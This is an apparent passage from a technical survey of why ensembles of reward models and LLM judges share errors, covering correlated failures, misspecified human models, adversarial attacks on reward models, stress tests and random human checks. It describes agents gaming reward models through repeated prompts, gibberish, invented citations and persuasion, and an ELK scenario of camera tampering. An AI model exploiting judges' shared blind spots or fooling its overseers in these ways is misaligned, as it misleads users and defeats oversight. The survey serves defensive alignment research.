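Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. Suppose three judges each approve 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. They judge good answers independently, but they all approve the same bad answers. If half of all answers are good, an answer with three approvals is good 72% of the time, but one with exactly two approvals is always good. With yes-or-no votes, the worst-case score accepts an answer only if every judge approves it, so here it would accept every bad answer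 that any judge approves.

### Why pairwise correlation misses joint failure

The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, but an exploit has to fool every judge to get past a worst-case score. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group of three or more fail together.

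In one of Chen's examples, three models each err on half of all questions, and each pair errs together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. It could be that on three quarters of the questions exactly two models fail, and on the rest none does, so the three never all fail together. But the pairwise statistics would all be the same if exactly one model failed on three quarters of the questions and all three failed on the remaining quarter.

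The difference matters more as the panel grows. Suppose each model errs on 25% of questions and each pair errs together on 10%, a correlation of 0.2. One possible cause is a common shock, where one question in 16 defeats every model and each model errs independently on 20% of the others. Another is that difficulty varies smoothly, from questions that almost every model answers correctly to a few that almost none does. (The calculation below gives a question's error rate x a probability density of 3(1 − x)².)

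| Number of models | All wrong, common shock | All wrong, smooth difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.35% |
| 67 | 6.3% | 0.002% |

Ten models have an effective number of about 3.6 in both cases. Adding models eventually removes almost every joint failure with smooth difficulty, but with a common shock the joint failure rate never falls below 6.25%, however many models the developer adds.

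Chen looked for this pattern in 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, 330 problems had answers from every model, and all 67 models were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model in which difficulty varies smoothly, fitted to the average latent correlation, predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1%. Fitting the correlation of each pair of models separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

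The joint failure rate is based on only seventeen events, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The ratio of the observed rate to the 2.1% prediction was about 2.5, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. In random subsets of the models, the ratio rose steadily with subset size, from 1 for pairs to 2.5 for all 67, as expected if the models share a common shock. Chen warns that the choice of correlation matters. Using the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results would have lowered the prediction to 0.16% and raised the ratio to 32.

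The format of a test also affects how many joint failures it can detect. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, no question was missed by all 52 models with complete answers. Chen then removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models. Of the 79 questions with complete results, 10 (12.7%) were missed by every model. A smaller panel is more likely to fail together, but the accuracy of the 11 models that took both versions also fell, from 66% to 51%. Multiple choice hides joint failures because some model usually guesses right. Even if 18 models chose at random among four options, they would all miss a question only 0.6% of the time.

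Some apparent joint failures come from mistakes in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that they all got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. In six of these, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they show that even an external answer key can contain errors.

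### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the errors that remain tend to be more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a task rating job applicants. On a leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

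Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture. This weakens the protection Liu describes, in which models that err usually choose different wrong answers, so their disagreement reveals the error.

Shared errors also affect how a judge scores an agent. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because they often chose the same wrong options as it did.

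Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity with a formula that subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure were 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The researchers' full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to the options and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

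Nine judges then marked free-response answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. After the researchers controlled for real accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

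This is a problem for training because an agent and its judge are often closely related language models. When they are, the judge is most likely to accept the answers that the agent gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers on multiple-choice tests and found that more accurate models were more similar to each other. This correlation doesn't identify a cause. Hossain and colleagues looked for a cause by training three open-weight models with reinforcement learning. The average correlation between the resulting judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training alone does not seem to explain why frontier judges' errors overlap.

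All these tests use fixed questions. Nobody searched for answers that would fool the whole panel, as an agent does when it trains against the panel's score. A joint failure rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained agent's answers would fool every judge, but it does show that many models share blind spots before any optimization begins.

### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared error is pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from text before anyone turns it into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships.

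The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models from both, using identical preference data and settings, so the preference data cannot have caused it.

All members of an ensemble built only on Llama would share this bias, but mixing in Gemma models would make the scores differ where the bias affects them. This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found, that ensembles are more useful when their members have different pretraining. But a misconception common on the internet can enter every base model, and mixing them would not reveal it.

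Reward models can also share errors because they were trained on the same preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. It measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models and correlated this with the rewards. Answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common in widely used preference datasets, and the paper suggests that reward models trained on these datasets may reward a familiar style instead of quality. If so, reward models from different developers would overrate the same style.

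The people who label the data can also share a bias. Goel and colleagues note that some biases of LLM judges, such as a preference for long answers, sometimes appear in human annotators too. If most annotators give extra credit for length or confidence, an accurate reward model will learn to do the same, whatever its architecture. More labels from similar annotators only make it learn the bias more precisely.

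Finally, all the models may rely on the same wrong assumption about how people choose. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a choice depends only on a score for each answer and random noise. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that having people choose between two answers is not enough to tell whether their preferences for different answers are correlated, but having them pick the best of three is.

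For example, suppose two long answers are almost identical and a third is short. Half of the people prefer long answers, half prefer short ones, and everyone chooses at random between the two long ones. Each pair of answers then splits people evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same score and implies that each would win a third of three-way choices, but the short answer would win half and each long answer a quarter. Every reward model fitted to the pairs would make the same wrong prediction, and collecting more pairs would not correct it.

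A wrong assumption can also change what a person seems to value. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a small grid world, where a person can walk to a reward at the top or one at the bottom. The person looks only a few steps ahead and notices only the bottom reward. A learner that assumes the person plans well, apart from random noise, concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of human choice impaired inference far more than irrationality that the learner knew about.

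### How a posterior becomes certain of a wrong answer

A Bayesian learner should remain unsure when it has little evidence, which seems to offer protection here. But more data can make the learner certain of something false if the hypotheses it considers don't include the true pattern of human judgment, a problem called misspecification.

The learner in the earlier example starts by treating leads of −1, 0 and 1 points for answer A over answer B as equally likely. A actually deserves one point more than B, but people unknowingly give B two extra points for its confident tone. They therefore choose as if A were one point worse, and only about 27% pick A. None of the learner's hypotheses includes this bias.

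| Votes | Votes for A | Lead of −1 | Lead of 0 | Lead of 1 (the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 40 | 11 | 98.5% | 1.5% | About 1 in 70 million |
| 100 | 27 | 99.998% | 0.002% | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

After 40 votes, a 95% lower bound on B's advantage is one point, so a cautious rule picks B. An ensemble would also pick B if all its members had learned from such votes. Checking predictions against new votes would not help either, because the learner predicts that 26.9% of people will choose A, and about 27% do.

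A learner that includes the bias as a hypothesis is no longer falsely certain, but it still can't determine the true lead from the votes. A lead of −1 without bias and a lead of 1 with a two-point bias predict exactly the same votes. If the learner considers them equally likely at the start, it ends up giving each a probability of about 50%, and more votes won't help it tell them apart.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Even then, it is unclear how to work out what the person wants, because the table doesn't separate their values from their mistakes. A model of the mistakes has to come from somewhere else, and Christiano argues that writing one is probably no easier than modelling human behaviour as a whole.

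The harm a small mistake in the assumed human model can do depends on the kind of mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when a learner picks the single reward that best fits a person's actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and the real human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a contrived human whose behaviour differs from the assumed model at exactly the actions in the data.

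They also proved a more encouraging result. If the probability of each action depends on the reward in a sufficiently regular way (strong log-concavity, with a constant c), then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(real human ‖ assumed human)

Improving the human model then lowers the upper bound on the error in proportion. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small differences did not produce large errors.

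However, the KL divergence in this bound compares the assumed human model with real people at the true reward, which the learner does not know. In the example of the confident tone, the assumed model predicts that 73% of people would choose A at the true lead, but only 27% do. The divergence is therefore large, and so is the error that the bound allows. Yet the learner ends up at the wrong lead of −1, where the assumed model fits the votes perfectly, so a good fit to the data is no evidence that the bound is small.

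### When real people would be persuaded

In the hardest case, the human model predicts people's judgments accurately. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement works. One answer accurately reports that the evidence is mixed, and 70% of people would approve of it. Another cites an invented study that looks convincing, and 90% would approve. A human model with plenty of data predicts both figures to within one percentage point.

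A lower bound on approval is then 69% for the honest answer and 89% for the false one, so the cautious score ranks the false one higher. Several accurate models would give the same ranking. A distance penalty would not help if the human model's training data contained many answers with convincing citations. Penalizing disagreement between people would favor the false answer even more, because people disagree more about the honest one.

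*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem for a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions could tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens out of view. The system can still be entirely correct about what people would see and how they would react.

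Making the human model more accurate does not solve this problem and can make it worse. An agent that exploits a quirk of a poor model may produce text that no person would find convincing, such as the repeated phrases in earlier examples, whereas an agent that learns to persuade an accurate model has learned methods that also work on people. Freezing the model prevents the agent from changing it during training, but the agent can still learn to persuade the model and later use the same methods on real users.

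More data about people's judgments would only narrow the range around 90%. The human model's uncertainty is about what people would say, and almost none of it remains here. People's approval of the answer cannot establish whether the cited study exists.

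## Ways to catch errors that all the models share

Anyone who looks up the invented study in the supplement example will find that it doesn't exist. The search catches the error because it adds evidence that the human models didn't have. To catch a shared error, developers always need something from outside the ensemble, such as new data, a controlled test, a person's verdict or an assumption about how errors arise.

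### Members that err differently

An ensemble can expose an error if at least one member doesn't make it. Developers can make this more likely by varying the members' pretraining, labellers or evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varied pretraining helped, but their reward models had all learned from the same labels and still rewarded length. Varying the labellers would help with biases that only some people have. Varying the evidence can help even when most people share the bias, for instance if one member looks up an answer's citations while the others only read its text.

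The rule for combining scores determines whether one model's differing score can change which answer is chosen. In the earlier example, ten models scored answer C 2.5 although it was worth −1, and they all scored answer B 1. Suppose a developer replaces one of the ten with a model that checks sources and correctly scores C −1. C's mean falls only to 2.15, and its mean minus one standard deviation is 1.10, so C still beats B under both rules. C's mean minus two standard deviations is 0.05 and its minimum is −1, so B wins under either of those rules.

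Developers can also train members to differ. When two features always appear together in the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simpler one, and so does every member of an ordinary ensemble. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, make a second model look for another explanation. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model as usual. It then trains the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled cases. With two classes, each unlabelled case adds a penalty proportional to

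−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of the classes. The expression in the brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew a class at random from its own probabilities. If both models give the class 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 10%, the penalty is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled cases contain the mismatched combinations of colour and shape, the second model learns to use only shape. In an experiment with handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour in training but a random colour in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3% right, close to guessing, and the better of D-BAT's two models got 90.2%. On medical images from an unfamiliar hospital,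 D-BAT raised the accuracy of cancer detection from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one. It made almost no difference on pictures of household and office items.

Two models can disagree without having learned different explanations, because one can simply reverse the other's predictions. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) therefore train several output heads to make predictions on the unlabelled cases that are as close to statistically independent as possible. A person then labels a few of the cases on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

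One test of this method, DivDis, used bird photographs. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. Each method was then scored on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis was 82.4% accurate, and an ordinary two-member ensemble was 34.8% accurate. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognize the birds.

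Reward models' shared preference for long answers would be a natural target. The unlabelled cases would have to include long, empty answers and short, good ones. One head might then learn to reward length and another usefulness, and a few careful human judgments could show which head to keep. Neither paper tested reward models or optimized an agent against the resulting model.

Both methods require every member to fit the original labels, so they can't remove a bias in the labels themselves. If people consistently chose the more confident answer, a member that ignored tone would fit the data worse, and training would push it back towards rewarding confidence. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that D-BAT fails when telling the unlabelled cases from the training data is easier than learning a new feature. The second model can then change its predictions on cases that resemble the unlabelled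 ones without learning anything new about quality.

### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Another approach is to look for errors before the agent finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to attack a target reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the attacker a reward of

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. The attacker earns this reward only if the target scores the answer above its average for the starting agent's answers. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward.

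The researchers kept the answers for which the gap between the two models' scores was unusually large. They paired each with an ordinary answer that the target model scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people and two language models to compare the attacker's answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer and the judge preferred the ordinary one:

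| Target | Example of a weakness | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% stands out. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks can fool LLM judges as well as reward models. Llama 405B is in the same model family as the target in that row, so the two may share an error that people and DeepSeek-R1 mostly don't make.

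Retraining made reward models harder to exploit. With real preference data, agents trained against the retrained models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic tests, retraining only slightly improved the best result an agent reached, so the main benefit was stability. The whole process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

This search tends to find individual errors and miss shared ones. If each score is the sum of real quality q, a shared error s and an individual error u, the attacker's reward is

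R₁ − λR₂ = (1 − λ)(q + s) + u₁ − λu₂

With λ = 10, each point by which only the target overrates an answer adds one point to the attacker's reward, while each point by which both models overrate it subtracts nine. For example, two answers might each be worth −1 and get 2.5 from the target. The attacker's reward is 12.5 for the answer that the second model scores correctly, but −22.5 for the one that the second model also scores 2.5, so the attacker learns to avoid answers that both models overrate. Even with λ = 1, shared errors would cancel out and the attacker would gain nothing by finding them.

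The results fit this explanation. Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that every reward model rates highly. Retraining could make such errors harder to notice, because it removes the errors specific to individual models, which caused disagreement, and leaves the shared ones.

The second reward model's mistakes can also spread to the retrained one, because nobody checks the new labels. People did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. Training on such pairs could teach a reward model to reject answers that are no worse than the ordinary ones.

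To find errors that all the models share, an attacker has to compare the models with a judge that doesn't make those errors, such as a person or an exact check. Amodei and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as a search for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, according to Bukharin and colleagues, who consider it expensive. A cheaper version would be to train an agent to maximize the ensemble's lowest score and have people read what it produces, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with agents trained on the mean score.

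### Modelling a hidden common cause

A statistical model can separate quality from shared bias if its assumptions about both are right. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect real quality, hidden confounders such as length, and direct links between a few pairs of judges.

CARE starts from a table with a row for each answer and a column for each judge. It computes the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows which judges' scores still vary together after one accounts for all the other judges. It then splits this matrix into two parts:

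inverse covariance = S − L

S has few non-zero entries and records direct links between judges. L has low rank because it comes from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights each judge by how closely it tracks that factor.

A second version is for answers that are either good or bad. It sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are known. It then estimates the typical scores for good and bad answers, with and without the confounder, from how the groups' scores vary together.

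The method relies on an outside assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. Where that is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor.

The tests of CARE used 12 public datasets and 11 to 20 small and medium-sized judges. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. On one of them, UltraFeedback, the average error was 0.623 points for CARE, 0.686 for the plain mean and 0.851 for a majority vote. On five of the other six datasets, the better of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method. But the wrong version can be less accurate than a majority vote. On SHP, a set of human preferences, one version got 69.5% right, a majority vote got 62.6% and the other version got 54.3%.

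CARE also reduced the effect of some known tricks. Adding a fake citation to an answer changed the plain mean of the judges' scores by 0.33 points on average and CARE's score by 0.23. The judges often accepted replies designed to look like the start of a solution. When these replies used the phrase "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67% of them and CARE accepted none. When they used the word "Solution", the majority vote accepted 56% and CARE accepted 37%.

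The guarantee for the first version requires quality and the confounders to affect the judges in perpendicular or nearly perpendicular patterns. Suppose quality raises the scores of four equally noisy judges by the same amount. A perpendicular confounder must then raise some scores and lower others, for example by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and a plain mean would already cancel it. A bias that raises all four scores equally has the same pattern as quality, so CARE can't separate the two. If that bias is also the strongest shared influence, CARE will give the most weight to the judges whose scores track it most closely.

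This may be one reason CARE did no better than a plain mean when Afrin and Shihab used it to pick the best of 32 maths solutions. Older methods that weight judges by estimated reliability have a similar problem. In Kohli's tests, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers.

### Changing the surface and keeping the content

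A controlled edit can reveal a shared bias without any assumption about its statistical pattern. The tester changes only an answer's layout, wording or length and scores both versions. Since the content is the same, a consistent difference in score is an error, even if every judge makes it. Suppose five reward models all add 0.8 points when an answer becomes a bulleted list. This creates no disagreement among the models, but comparing the two versions reveals the increase. The tester has to know, independently of the models, that the edit made the answer no better.

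In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) use controlled changes to separate gains in content from gains from exploitable features such as format. When they used the results to correct language models, the models' win rate with human raters rose by 8.3 percentage points.

Earlier work by the same researchers shows that reward hacking is easier to detect when the true goal can be measured. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on agents in video games and simulated robots. Two of the detectors compared the training reward with a separate measure of the true goal. Together, all six detectors found 82% of the cases that experts had identified, and 78% of their alarms were correct. Developers have no such measure for most essays or advice.

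A judge that ignores content can still pass a test of surface changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven LLM judges kept their verdict for an average of 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but detected only 31.9% of the edits that changed the substance. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%. Removing hedges makes a claim stronger than the evidence supports, and the judges detected this only 21% of the time.

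Good stress tests therefore include changes that should alter the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that reverse an answer's meaning with new layouts, paraphrases, and longer or shorter versions. In the supplement example, a tester could replace a real citation with an invented one and see whether the score falls.

Stress tests cover only the features somebody thought to vary. A tester who hasn't noticed that agents leave out numbers to avoid factual errors won't test for that. The edits can also go wrong, especially if a language model writes them and changes the meaning in a way the judges also miss.

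### Referring uncertain cases

Another option is to use the models of human judgment for easy cases and send the rest to a better judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model's confidence to decide which cases need human review, and Kohli notes that the method has provable guarantees. According to Hahami and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger LLM judge. The better judge's verdict provides outside input, but only in cases where the first judge is unsure.

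The majority vote of Kohli's nine-judge panel was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. The judges disagreed on 681 items, and a perfect reviewer of those items would have corrected 251 of the errors, or 90%. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so a rule that refers items for review only when judges disagree would miss them.

Leaving 29 errors in 1,000 items may be acceptable on a fixed test. But an agent trained against this system would earn high scores for answers that all nine judges wrongly accept, and no reviewer would see those answers.

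A stronger judge can also miss the errors that the first judge misses. If both use a rubric that leaves out important kinds of failure, as in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, referring a case to the stronger judge doesn't add the missing criteria.

### Random human checks

Developers therefore also need to check answers at random, including those on which every model agrees. If a share e of the answers contains an error and the checker always recognizes it, the chance that m random checks all miss it is

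(1 − e)ᵐ

For an error in 5% of answers, 59 checks bring this chance down to 4.8%, so they find at least one case with just over 95% probability. Rarer errors need more checks, and so do errors that checkers often overlook:

| Share of answers with the error | Checker always recognizes it | Recognizes it half the time | Recognizes it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
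| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The last column resembles the supplement example, where 90% of people approved the false answer. Giving checkers the time and tools to look up the cited study could move them to the first column, which would save far more work than hiring more checkers who only read the text. If 59 checks find no errors, recognizable errors probably affect less than 5% of answers, but there may still be some.

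The checks should sample the optimized agent's answers. In an earlier example, exploits that escaped the disagreement penalty made up 0.1% of an agent's ordinary answers but 63% of the answers that best-of-1,000 selected. Checking 59 ordinary answers would find such an exploit only about 6% of the time, while checking three selected answers would find one 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the agent, so developers have to repeat the checks during training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that could help with the timing. It relies on the probabilities the agent assigns to text, not on a judge's scores, and it detected when an agent trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

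The checkers should also be people the agent has not influenced. A regular user may trust the agent's citations or expect its style, and will then approve answers that an outsider would question. Even outsiders lose some independence if the agent trains on all their verdicts, because it can learn what convinces them. Developers can guard against this by keeping some verdicts out of training and using them only to measure quality.

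Random checks can correct an average as well as find individual errors. If the human model gives 10,000 answers an average score of 2, and checkers find that it overrates a random sample of them by 0.5 on average, the corrected average is 1.5. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, 100 checks are enough to estimate this correction to within about 0.2 points. When the checkers also make mistakes, Afrin and Shihab's two-anchor method can help estimate how much the model's errors vary.

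Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correction methods can at most halve the number of true labels needed. It is also unsafe to use all the labels on cases where the models disagree, because that would leave the unanimous verdicts untested. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, this approach did no better than choosing cases at random.

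### Guarantees from keeping the truth in view

Two theoretical proposals are meant to protect even against errors that nobody has thought to test for. In both, the agent keeps many hypotheses about the world and acts as if a pessimistic but plausible one were true.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to a list of world models and updates those probabilities from its observations. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a chosen level. It then looks for the behaviour with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, act in its place.

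Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. Designers don't need to specify which events they fear. The list includes models in which everything is familiar until the new event occurs, after which the reward drops to zero. Past observations can't rule out such a model, so the agent avoids the event.

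The true world model has to be on the list, and the calculations are far beyond real systems. The second result also covers only unprecedented events. Flattery is common in human conversation, so an agent could flatter its users without doing anything unprecedented.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a separate guard that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. One of the paper's bounds uses a general property of Bayesian learning. If the true hypothesis has prior probability P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δP. This holds because the expected value of the posterior's reciprocal never rises when the data come from the true hypothesis, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

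The guard keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least δP and finds the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts for the action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is among them, so the real probability of harm is no higher than this maximum. The guard blocks the action if the maximum is above a chosen limit.

In the earlier ten-vote example, each of the three possible leads for answer A started with a probability of one third, so the cut-off is 1.7% when δ = 5%. The guard would drop the lead of −1, whose probability fell to 1%, and keep the leads of 0 and 1.

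The guarantee fails if the truth is not among the hypotheses. In the confident-tone example, where every hypothesis assumed unbiased votes, the probability of the true lead soon fell far below the 1.7% cut-off, so the guard would have dropped the true lead.

A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but each hypothesis then starts with a lower probability. If the true one starts at one in a million, the cut-off is one in 20 million. Many alarming hypotheses would stay above it for a long time, so the guard might block nearly everything. Developers also don't know P, so they have to guess how low to set the cut-off.

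If the list does include the bias, the guard would keep both explanations and treat the choice between A and B as unresolved, because the votes alone can't show which answer is better. A developer could then resolve it by rewriting both answers in the same tone and asking new people to compare them.
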